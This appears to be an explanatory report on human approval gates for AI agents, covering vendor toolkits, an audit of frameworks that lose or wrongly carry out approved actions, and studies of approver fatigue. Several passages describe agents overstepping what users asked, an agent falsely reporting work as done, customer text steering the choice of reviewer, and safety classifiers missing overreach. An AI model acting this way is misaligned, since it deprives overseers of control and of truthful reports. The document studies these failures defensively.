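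The OpenAI toolkit ties each ordinary approval to the ID of one tool call, so approving one refund isn't meant to cover the next. A developer can also record an "always approve", which lets later calls to that tool run without asking. The toolkit can't tell whether a person was involved. OpenAI's sample code prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending call in a loop. The loop is obviously a placeholder, but a developer who never replaces it will have a system that logs approvals nobody gave. As Holloran notes, the toolkit records the decision and leaves it to the developer to store who made it and when.

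Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building with AI models, offers two ways for an agent to get a user's approval before acting. With user confirmation, the agent stops and passes the function's name and values to the application, which asks the user to approve or reject them. With return of control, the agent passes the whole call to the application, which can let the user edit the values before it carries out the action itself. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates both on an assistant that books time off. An employee asks for three days, and the agent checks that against the employee's balance of five. If the employee then changes the form to 100 days, the agent's check no longer applies, and the company's own software has to reject the request.

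The employee's manager never appears in that example. Both mechanisms are for applications whose user is also the approver, as AWS acknowledges in its guidance, so with the furniture refund the question would go to the customer. For separate reviewers AWS recommends Step Functions, which pauses the workflow and issues a token, a string that identifies the waiting step. An approval application receives the token, shows the reviewer the request and returns the token with the answer. The developer can set a time limit and send expired requests to a backup reviewer or to management, or apply a default, which AWS says should typically block the action. Step Functions comes closest to what the supplier needs, but the supplier has to build the approval application. The reviewer's name is held in that application, so an auditor will need its logs as well as Amazon's.

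Unlike AWS, UiPath gives the approver a task with a form, on which the developer can make some fields read-only and let her edit others. By default the agent decides when to escalate, based on its instructions, and UiPath warns that this is not deterministic. The supplier would again depend on the model to detect that 4,000 is more than 500. When approval is required every time, UiPath recommends moving it outside the agent. The agent also chooses the values that go into the form, so a form that looks correct can show the wrong refund.

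Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry Agent Service, pauses reliably but has no approver role and no built-in approval record, according to Bertram. It also accepts shared access keys unless an administrator turns them off. Anyone who finds such a key can approve a refund, and the system can't identify who did.

Chat can still be used with a formal approval step. Microsoft has a course on building agent approvals with Teams and Power Automate, its workflow product. In an example from Agno, an engineer asks the agent in Slack to add a column to a production database, but an administrator has to approve the change in a separate console. The request and the decision go into a database, where they survive a restart. The engineer keeps the convenience of chat and the decision doesn't depend on interpreting a chat message, but the administrator has one more console to watch.

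That drawback grows with each product a company adopts. If the supplier runs its refund agent on LangGraph and its contract agent on UiPath, the finance manager gets requests in two places and two formats, and each product keeps a separate record. AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, a draft for a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, says that frameworks share no standard way to handle these pauses.

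### Agents that ask their own user

Personal agents avoid most of these difficulties because they don't have to find someone to ask. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are assistants that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot may do on its own and review its work, and they can pause it at any time. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relates OpenAI's example of a tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The dot needed only his approval because the invoice was his.

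OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists permission settings that range from asking before every action to allowing all of them, and notes that actions that are hard to undo may get extra review. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar choice in Work, the French AI company's agent. Before Work sends an email or changes a file in another service, the user can approve that one action or allow the function for the rest of the session.

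Some of these approvals cover more than they seem to. Since December, ChatGPT dots can sign in to websites with saved passwords if the user agrees. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot stays signed in after one approval until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A user who approves a sign-in so that the dot can check a delivery date therefore also leaves it signed in to the shop after the check.

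This arrangement works less well when an employee's personal agent does company work. Dots are available on business plans, and people can reach them through Slack and Teams. An employee whose dot drafts a supplier contract will get a prompt and can click yes, whether or not she is authorized to sign contracts. Her employer can set a policy on when ChatGPT asks, but the prompt still goes to her. Her answer shows that she wanted the contract sent, not that the company agreed to it.

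### Finding the person who can decide

Business software therefore needs a way to determine who should approve a request such as "refund, 4,000 dollars, order 8841". The vendors' examples mostly skip this step. DBOS reads one administrator's address from an environment variable (a setting kept outside the code), and Bell's code sends every request to `admin_user_1`. A fixed name is easy to audit, but it stops working when that person is ill, resigns or requested the refund themselves.

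Sending the request to a group lets someone else answer when one person is away. But if the developer hasn't decided in advance whether one yes is enough and whether one no is final, conflicting answers cause the same problem as in the finance channel. A group can also be slower than a single person if each member assumes that another will answer.

A company directory lists who reports to whom, but spending authority often doesn't follow reporting lines. The agent also has no manager. If the software treats the agent as part of the support team, the directory leads to the head of support, who is the wrong person to approve a refund of this size.

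Holloran proposes having software check that whoever clicks "approve" is allowed to carry out the action by hand. A support worker who can't issue a 5,000-dollar refund shouldn't be able to approve an agent's request to issue one. This check is a good minimum, and it rules out the head of support if he has no refund rights. But it covers only technical permission, so it would accept a junior bookkeeper whose login happens to allow refunds of any amount. It would also reject a director who has no account in the payment system, even if company policy requires that director's consent for very large refunds.

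The supplier needs its own table that lists, for each kind of action and range of amounts, the role that decides, the person who holds that role today and their deputy. The deputy's row needs dates and a limit. If the finance manager can approve up to 5,000 dollars and her deputy up to 2,500, a timeout that passes the 4,000-dollar refund to the deputy sends it to someone who can't approve it. The finance director has the authority to approve it, but passing it to the director may weaken the review, because the director knows less about damaged desks and has less time to look.

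Somebody has to fill in that table and keep it current, which is organisational work that a framework can't do. OpenAI (2026) sells a customer-service agent called Presence and lets the client company set when the agent needs approval and when a person takes over. OpenAI's engineers and selected partners lead each deployment, which includes establishing the permissions and policies. The supplier could do the same work in a spreadsheet in an afternoon, but keeping the spreadsheet correct after the next reorganisation is harder.

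Ordinary code should look up the approver based on the action and the amount. The agent has read the case and can read the directory, so it can suggest a name. But if it made the choice, a customer could write "Tom in support already knows about this, please check with him", and the agent might send the request to Tom. AWS warns against letting a model that has read untrusted text judge how risky its own request is, and the same reasoning applies to choosing the reviewer.

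None of this reaches a person outside the company. Suppose an advertising agency's agent needs a client's consent before it publishes a campaign. The client has no account in the agency's Slack or its approval console, and won't want one just to answer a single question, so the agency usually has to use email. For reviewers without access to the approval system, AWS suggests a link to a document that sets out the case, with a short expiry time. The client can then see what the agent proposes to publish, but so can anyone else who has the link. If a reply comes from the client's address, the agency still has to work out whether the person who wrote it could commit the client's budget.

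## Does a recorded approval control what happens next?

Suppose the supplier has found the right person, and the finance manager has seen the refund and clicked "approve". The refund may still never go out, or it may go out after the reason for approving it no longer applies. If she clicks "reject", the refund may go out anyway. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in three places: the model, which chooses the next tool call; the framework, which pauses and resumes the agent; and the surrounding workflow, which routes the answer to one branch or another.

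### Two obligations

The audit tests two obligations separately. Refusal safety means that refused work never happens. A gate that blocks everything would meet this obligation but be useless, so the audit also tests authorization completeness, which means that approved work gets done within a set number of steps, as long as it is still possible and valid.

In symbols, a decision contains a set A of approved actions, a set D of refused effects and a set C of conditions. Let done(H) be the set of actions that the business system shows as complete after H steps. Refusal safety requires that nothing in D happens after the decision, even if the agent later reverses it. Completeness requires that

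a ∈ done(H) for every a in A that is still feasible and whose conditions in C still hold.

The work still owed is A minus done(H). If the approver changes her mind, A is whatever her latest decision says.

Suppose a customer wants two orders cancelled, and the manager approves the first and refuses the second. An agent that does nothing respects the refusal but fails to carry out the approved cancellation. To check their method, Deng and colleagues tested software that never acted and software that always acted. The software that never acted prevented all 100 refused effects but completed none of the 100 approvals, and the software that always acted did the reverse.

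They scored each run from the records in the business system, because an agent can write "both orders are cancelled" after cancelling only one. When an approved action was missing, they ran it on a separate copy of the data to confirm that it would still have worked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Beyond Approved Actions* that a check becomes self-attestation if the agent reports its own results.

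Even a check of the business records can miss an unapproved change if it covers too few of them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has approval to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, also inserts a notification. The call returns success and the invoice is correctly marked as paid, but the notification is in a different table, so rereading the invoice won't reveal it. The two obligations don't cover this case well, since the approver neither approved the notification nor refused it.

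### Models: no refused actions, some forgotten approvals

Deng and colleagues tested the models with the tools of a simulated online shop from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They wrote 100 situations in which a person had to answer a proposal, and ran each one twice per model from the same starting data, once with an approval and once with a refusal.

GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. None of the three carried out a refused action in any of the 300 refusal runs. With only 100 refusal runs per model, the audit can't exclude a failure rate of up to 3.7% for each. A smaller test added pressure, such as an urgent shipping deadline or an older, broader consent left in the conversation. The models respected all 72 refusals and completed all 72 actions that had a matching approval.

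The seven approved actions left unfinished had different causes. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two orders, then asked again about the second, which the person had already approved. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not finish an approved exchange before the conversation moved on. But in one of the seven, GPT-6.1-Sol disclosed a price difference and asked for confirmation, which may have been right. The audit counts that case as unfinished but separates it from clear omissions, so seven somewhat overstates the number of mistakes.

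The researchers then ran 3,300 more approvals with various prompts, and 68 of them, about 2%, remained unfinished. Restating exactly what the person had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on the same 30 tasks. It didn't help Claude Haiku 5.5, which became less reliable on three of those tasks and more reliable on two. With a running list of what the person had approved and what the agent had completed, every model finished 150 out of 150. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, and the researchers call the comparisons exploratory. Still, such a list takes little effort to add, and ordinary code can keep it.

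They also deliberately chose difficult situations, so 2% is not a forecast for the furniture supplier. At that rate, 150 approved refunds a year would leave three customers waiting for their money. Those cases would be hard to find, because anyone who looked up the refund would see that the manager had approved it.

### Workflows that act after "Reject"

A model that respects refusals can't help if the software around it never reads the answer. n8n is a tool for building automations, called workflows, by connecting steps in a diagram, and many people share theirs publicly. Deng and colleagues examined 5,606 public workflows, found 267 that pause for an outside response, and selected 100 whose approval paths they could interpret. They replayed the steps after the answer in each workflow, first with "Approve" and then with "Reject", and intercepted outgoing requests so that nothing reached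 a real customer.

Of the 100 workflows, 33 didn't finish, two failed even when the answer was yes, and six didn't allow a fair comparison. Of the remaining 59, 55 stopped after "Reject" and four went ahead. Three of those four never checked the answer. One sent a customer a response, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but the next step wrote "Approved" in the status field. When the researchers changed that word to "Pending", the workflow behaved correctly.

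All four of these diagrams include an approval step, so a check for one would have passed them. Four failures in 59 workflows is a rate of 6.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 16%. The researchers selected the workflows by hand, so even that range is weak evidence about businesses in general. It is also unclear whether anyone uses the four faulty workflows. The faults are in the individual diagrams, so a new version of n8n wouldn't fix them.

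Deng and colleagues provide a tool that scans n8n workflows for answers that no step tests and statuses written in as a fixed word. The supplier could also run a test that many developers apparently forget, by pressing "Reject" on a test refund and checking that no money moves.

### Approved work that disappears on resumption

The framework tests used fixed model proposals, so any lost work had to come from the software that pauses and resumes the agent.

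Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer wrap a tool so that it needs approval before it runs, as Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* explains. Deng and colleagues gave version 2.14.0 three tasks, each with two order cancellations waiting for approval in parallel. When the approvals arrived one after the other, or in separate replies, ADK made both cancellations. When a single combined reply approved both, ADK made only one, even though both approvals were on record. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. Three tasks is a small sample, but the fault appeared every time with a combined reply and never otherwise, so it is very probably a bug in how ADK handles combined replies. Sending the replies separately avoids it. Google has since released version 2.15.1, and a team whose approvers answer several requests at once should repeat the test on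 whichever version it runs.

The loss was much larger in CrewAI, another framework. CrewAI can pause a procedure, show a person some output and choose the next step based on the answer, according to its *Human Feedback in Flows*. The audit found that in version 1.15.37, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened, although CrewAI had saved every approval. None of the 672 refused actions happened.

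The problem occurred when the procedure paused at a router, which chooses between branches, or at a join, which waits for several parallel branches to finish. Suppose the supplier's procedure requires both a warehouse check and the finance manager's approval before it pays a refund. The warehouse check finishes, the procedure pauses for the manager, and she approves the next morning. When CrewAI resumes, it still has the warehouse's result and her answer, but it has lost the record that the join was waiting for her branch, so it never schedules the refund. Because nothing crashes, there may be no error message to alert anyone.

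Exactly half of the actions were lost, or eight for each of the 42 reused proposals. This suggests that certain combinations of test conditions always fail, not that each CrewAI approval has an even chance of getting lost. The 672 cases also aren't independent, because the 42 proposals involve only 20 customers. A procedure without parallel branches or routers may never trigger the fault.

Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of CrewAI's code so that it restored the join's record of what was outstanding and finished handling the other branches. The repaired copy completed all 672 approvals. They applied the changes together, so it isn't clear whether each one is necessary.

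CrewAI released the audited version on 7 November 2026. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's notes, lists no fix for the lost step in the versions up to 24 November. The closest entry, from 12 November, describes a change that keeps the outputs of earlier steps when a procedure resumes after human feedback. That sounds like a different fault, because in the audit the scheduling was lost but the earlier outputs were kept.

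Other designs passed, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph. When the researchers ran saved proposals through these two, both carried out every approved action in the valid runs, including runs that continued from a saved state. This may be partly because the application has to answer each pending approval separately, as OpenAI describes, so a combined "yes to both" reaches the SDK as two decisions. Mastra, which pauses inside a single step, also passed a pilot with deletions, emails and payments. The tests were small, since two of the models had only 36 runs each across the OpenAI SDK and LangGraph, and the third had somewhat more. LangGraph also still has the problem of matching answers to questions by their order.

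### A transfer that was valid when approved

Agno's fault is harder to avoid, because the approved action does happen, exactly as approved. Agno's *User Confirmation* tells developers that pausing a tool until someone confirms it gives them "complete control" over execution. Deng and colleagues tested version 3.1.12 with simulated banking tools. A person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. While the agent was paused, another authorized payment went through. With invented numbers, the sequence looks like this:

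| Step | Event | Balance | Left after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes a $4,000 transfer and pauses | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | The manager approves it, provided $5,000 remains | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | Another approved payment of $2,000 settles | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | The agent resumes and Agno runs the stored transfer | $4,000 | |

At step 2 the transfer is fine. At step 3 the condition becomes false, so completeness no longer requires the transfer. The agent should now go back to the manager, but Agno finds a tool call marked as confirmed and runs it. This happened in all four test cases with each of the three models. Two of the models needed an adapted procedure to reach the pause, but the model makes little difference here, since the framework runs the stored call before the model can reassess it.

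Most of the protections described so far would not have caught this. The right person approved paying the right amount to the right account, and the agent changed nothing afterwards. Binding an approval to an exact action only prevents changes to the action, and here the account balance changed.

In a second test, a person confirmed one transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer in the message that resumed the agent. In all four cases, Agno made the old transfer before processing the new message. A developer can't rely on the conversation to cancel a call, so a withdrawal has to reject the pending call directly. In a third test, the agent handed its remaining approved work to a specialist agent. GPT-6.1-Sol lost none of this work, while Claude Haiku 5.5 left some undone in seven of 16 runs, though the two models were tested with different procedures.

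The audit reports no tested repair for the outdated transfer. Agno has issued two versions since, and Releasebot's *Agno Release Notes* (2026) lists no new check for changed conditions in either. Version 3.2.0 stopped a double click in Slack from running a tool twice. It also made the person who started a run the only one who can answer its approval requests in Slack, unless the developer names other approvers. Under that default, the support employee would answer the refund request instead of the finance manager.

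Agno has fixed related faults before. In earlier releases, a second protected call in the same run could go ahead under the approval given to the first, according to Agno's changelog. Agno's *HITL confirmations propagate to tool execution on deserialization* (2026) describes another fix that makes an approval apply to the right tool after the software saves and reloads a run. In both cases, the software had failed to tie an approval to one action. A framework can correct that by itself, but it can't detect that a transfer depends on a 5,000-dollar reserve unless somebody has written the reserve down in a form that code can check.

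### Checking again at the last moment

The simplest repair is to give the transfer tool the reserve as a minimum balance, so the payment system can refuse a transfer that would go below it. The system has to check the balance and make the payment in a single operation. Otherwise two simultaneous 4,000-dollar transfers could both pass a check against the same 10,000-dollar balance and together leave 2,000.

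Zhang and colleagues propose a more general system, EffectMatch, which ties an approval to one execution and to the state of the task when the person gave it. If the company blocklists the vendor after someone approves invoice 4711, the approval no longer counts. For databases that allow it, the system makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the person approved, and undoes it all if the two don't match. In the developers' own tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect one. The database version works only in a restricted configuration that the developers registered in advance.

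Someone still has to decide which changes make an approval invalid. If the supplier ties the manager's approval to the exact account balance, every incoming payment will cancel it and she will have to approve the transfer again, perhaps several times a day. If the supplier leaves out the vendor's status, the blocklisting will go unnoticed. An explicit condition such as "at least 5,000 dollars remains" avoids both problems if the manager can state what matters to her.

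*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry saying "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the document she approved, under which policy, or for which route through the workflow. In the paper's design, a program called an adapter holds the only credential for the irreversible action, like the custodian in SUDP. Before acting, the adapter checks that the workflow passed through the required gate, that the policy is the one in force when the transaction began, and that the item is identical to the one approved. If the workflow is reusing an older decision, the adapter also checks that the circumstances match and that the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid.

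This would stop an agent that skips the gate. It apparently wouldn't stop the outdated transfer unless the workflow also rechecked the balance, because neither the transfer nor the policy had changed. The evidence for the design is also preliminary. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on synthetic workflow plans and reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but they didn't compare it with an approval system in use.

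Stricter checks at the last moment can conflict with the duty to finish approved work. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the action starts, so it faces the same trade-off as Bell's payment cards. If the system crashes after marking the approval but before paying the invoice, the invoice stays unpaid until someone grants a new approval. For a 4,000-dollar payment, that is probably better than paying twice, as long as someone notices that the invoice is unpaid.

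In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, if the payment service fails after the approval is recorded, the adapter repeats the request with an idempotency key, a label computed from the approval record that lets the service detect and ignore repeats. This depends on the payment service honouring the key. For ordinary applications, Holloran recommends a simpler version, in which the application labels each action with the ID of its tool call and rejects any repeat of that ID. This version depends on the application having a record of whether the first attempt went through, which it won't have if it crashed after paying and before saving.

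When a payment service accepts a request but its reply is lost, even EffectMatch can't determine whether the money moved. It classifies the result as indeterminate and holds back the tasks that depend on it. Someone at the supplier then has to check the bank account before anyone approves the refund again.

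## Do people who approve actions examine them?

An approval gate protects the furniture supplier only if the finance manager notices when a refund is wrong. The decision rule assumed that she catches half of the wrong refunds, but that figure was invented. In three experiments from 2026, people reviewing AI agents' actions caught from 14% to 76% of the actions they should have refused. The rate seems to depend on how many requests people see, how common the bad ones are and what each request shows. None of the experiments involved staff approving payments for their employer.

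### One dangerous command in a long session

The lowest figure comes from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask a developer for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

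Each tester met one dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate stayed flat throughout. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but the early and late refusal rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

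The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Using the testers as well as the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had a reason to want them. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

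The bigger difficulty is that a refund is easier to read than a shell command. If the supplier's agent proposes 150 large refunds a year, the finance manager sees about three a week, so she never reaches a fiftieth prompt in one afternoon. Her catch rate could be far above 13.6%. Someone who gets 200 requests a day from a company's agents works in conditions much more like the testers'.

A classifier can also reach a high catch rate by refusing everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for an earlier version of its classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go further than the user wanted. The classifier first runs a fast check that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower one that reasons about the blocked actions. Both checks read the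 user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. The furniture refund would be even harder to judge, because nothing in the customer's chat shows whether finance agrees. Anthropic recommends that even users of its own product review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

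### What a careless answer is worth

With a catch rate of 13.6% and the other inputs unchanged, the break-even loss rises from 300 dollars to 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.136), or about 1,100 dollars. Asking about the 4,000-dollar refund is still worthwhile, because it saves about 11 dollars on average and costs 3. At the 5% rate that testers reached after 50 prompts, the break-even loss is 3,000 dollars, and asking about the same refund saves only 4 dollars on average.

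This calculation somewhat overstates the cost of careless approvers, because it assumes that they spend four and a half minutes on each request. An approver who clicks after ten seconds costs 11 cents, which lowers the break-even loss to only about 40 dollars. The true break-even loss lies between the two figures, since the request also interrupts the approver and delays the customer. Quick approval also carries a risk that the formula omits. If the supplier believes that the manager catches half of all errors, it may give the agent more access than it would if it knew the real rate.

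Suppose instead that a classifier reviewed refunds first and did as well on them as on commands, though nobody has shown that it would. The share of wrong refunds among those reaching the manager would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. If she then caught only 5% of those, as the testers did with the commands that the classifier missed, asking her a 3-dollar question would pay for itself only on refunds above about 26,000 dollars.

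### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the finance manager catches half of them, she will approve 99% of what she sees. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. That suggests people do push back when asked about something they care about and can still change. However, users often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors and can't be compared directly with 13.6%.

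Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off Claude Code's permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people or their work.

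Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of a faster tool. Another stopped reading requests altogether when they had three hours to deliver some work.

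These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate how carefully they read. They also report being selective, which is encouraging. About 77% say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% say they look harder at unexpected requests. A dangerous request is therefore more likely to get attention if it looks dangerous.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both). A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in the script. Public reports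 can't show how often review fails, because people don't file one when an approver catches a mistake. They do suggest that fatigue often leads people to turn approval prompts off, and better wording can't help once the prompts are off.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Standing rules should reduce the number of questions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each supervised a personal assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

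One group of 34 people decided on every action. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Total time per person |
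|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model decides or refers | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own standing rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, with setup |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Only 15 unrequested actions ran because of an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, someone had said before the exercise that the assistant should never do a particular thing but had then set its category to "ask". They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

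Yan can't explain why this group approved more often than the others, because the designs differed in several ways. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only this group's difference from the group that decided on every action remained statistically reliable. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group later, although the original randomised sample gave a similar result. No participant's money or messages were at risk. Some approvals counted as wrong were sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone did.

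Even the group that decided on everything caught 60%, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Its members read plain descriptions of ordinary actions, answered only 18 questions, and saw an unrequested action more than a third of the time. An approver who expects something to be wrong will probably check more carefully than one who hasn't seen a bad request for a month.

This is a reason for the supplier to set firm rules wherever it can. If it bans refunds to accounts that didn't pay for the order, the outcome doesn't depend on whoever is on duty, as it would if the agent had to ask about each one. Automatic review also depends on a person's judgment if it refers doubtful actions to someone for approval. Yan's model referred every unrequested action, and people still approved 46% of them. Claude Code's automatic mode blocks the action instead, and Claude then looks for a safer way or asks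 the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

### Invoices, payments and loans

The closest test of ordinary business approval involved no agents. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) asked lawyers and billing specialists to approve or dispute 50 law firm invoices, some real and some synthetic, under a set of billing guidelines. Measured against answers established by nine experts, experienced lawyers scored 72%, early-career lawyers 70% and experienced non-lawyers 68%. On average, a review took three to five minutes and cost a little over 4 dollars, so the 3 dollars assumed for the finance manager is realistic.

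The reviewers were worse at identifying which charges broke the guidelines. The best group scored 0.43 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that were correct. An approver can evidently be right to dispute an invoice but mistaken about which charges are at fault.

The researchers work for Onit, which sells software to legal departments, and concluded that AI models did the job better. The sample was small, with only 11 reviewers in the breakdown by person. Reviewers had no background on the cases, and the experts often disagreed among themselves about why a charge was improper. The scores also combine wrongful approvals with wrongful disputes, so none of them gives a value for q in the formula. Still, the reviewers got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong, even though they had several minutes for each invoice and knew that checking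 it was their whole task.

Professionals don't reliably correct an AI system's advice either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, ran an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). Bias across many loan decisions is harder to notice than a wrong refund, but the participants were making the kind of decision they make at work.

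Approvers at Citigroup companies missed enormous sums in three accidents. In one of them, in April 2024, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it was posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The third check may have worked because that employee was looking at different information from the other two.

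In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon about 7.8 million dollars in interest, but it also sent them nearly 894 million dollars of principal. The three people who handled the payment all believed that ticking one field would keep the principal inside the bank, but the instructions required ticking three. BTW Media reports that the final warning did not show the total or that principal would leave the bank. A fourth approver with the same screen and the same belief would probably not have stopped the payment.

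In London in May 2022, a clear warning didn't stop a trader from approving a mistaken order. The trader meant to sell 58 million dollars of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for 444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's financial regulator, describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits that nobody could override stopped 248 billion dollars of the order. Another pop-up then showed the remaining total, about 196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Other automatic controls suspended most of the rest, but shares worth 1.4 billion were sold before the trader cancelled the order, and the firm lost 48 million dollars.

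The trader was confirming their own order, which is a weaker check than a second person's approval. The regulator criticised the pop-up and also faulted the firm for having no hard limit on the total size of such an order. The New York desk had been using one since 2013.

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so we can't tell from them how many bad payments the bank's approvers stop. But they suggest that some amounts should never reach an approver. If the supplier has never sold an order for more than $50,000, its software should reject a $4 million refund without asking the finance manager.

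### Designing the request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what to show an approver. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, and an approver who sees only the last step can't tell.

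Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions on requests of this general sort, half of which they should have refused. Each person used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
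| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence in a sentence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") made decisions faster and seemed to prevent more bad approvals than the log did. But the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may be due to chance. The statement didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of steps.

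People took 17 seconds longer with the fullest screen than with the short description, which costs 19 cents at 40 dollars an hour. If 2% of requests are wrong, the extra errors caught would justify that cost when approving a wrong request loses more than about 30 dollars. But people using the fullest screen also refused more good requests. If each wrongful refusal costs the supplier 100 dollars in goodwill, the threshold rises to around 960 dollars. These figures are only a guide, because the increase in wrongful refusals could be due to chance and catch rates would probably be lower in a business where bad requests are rare.

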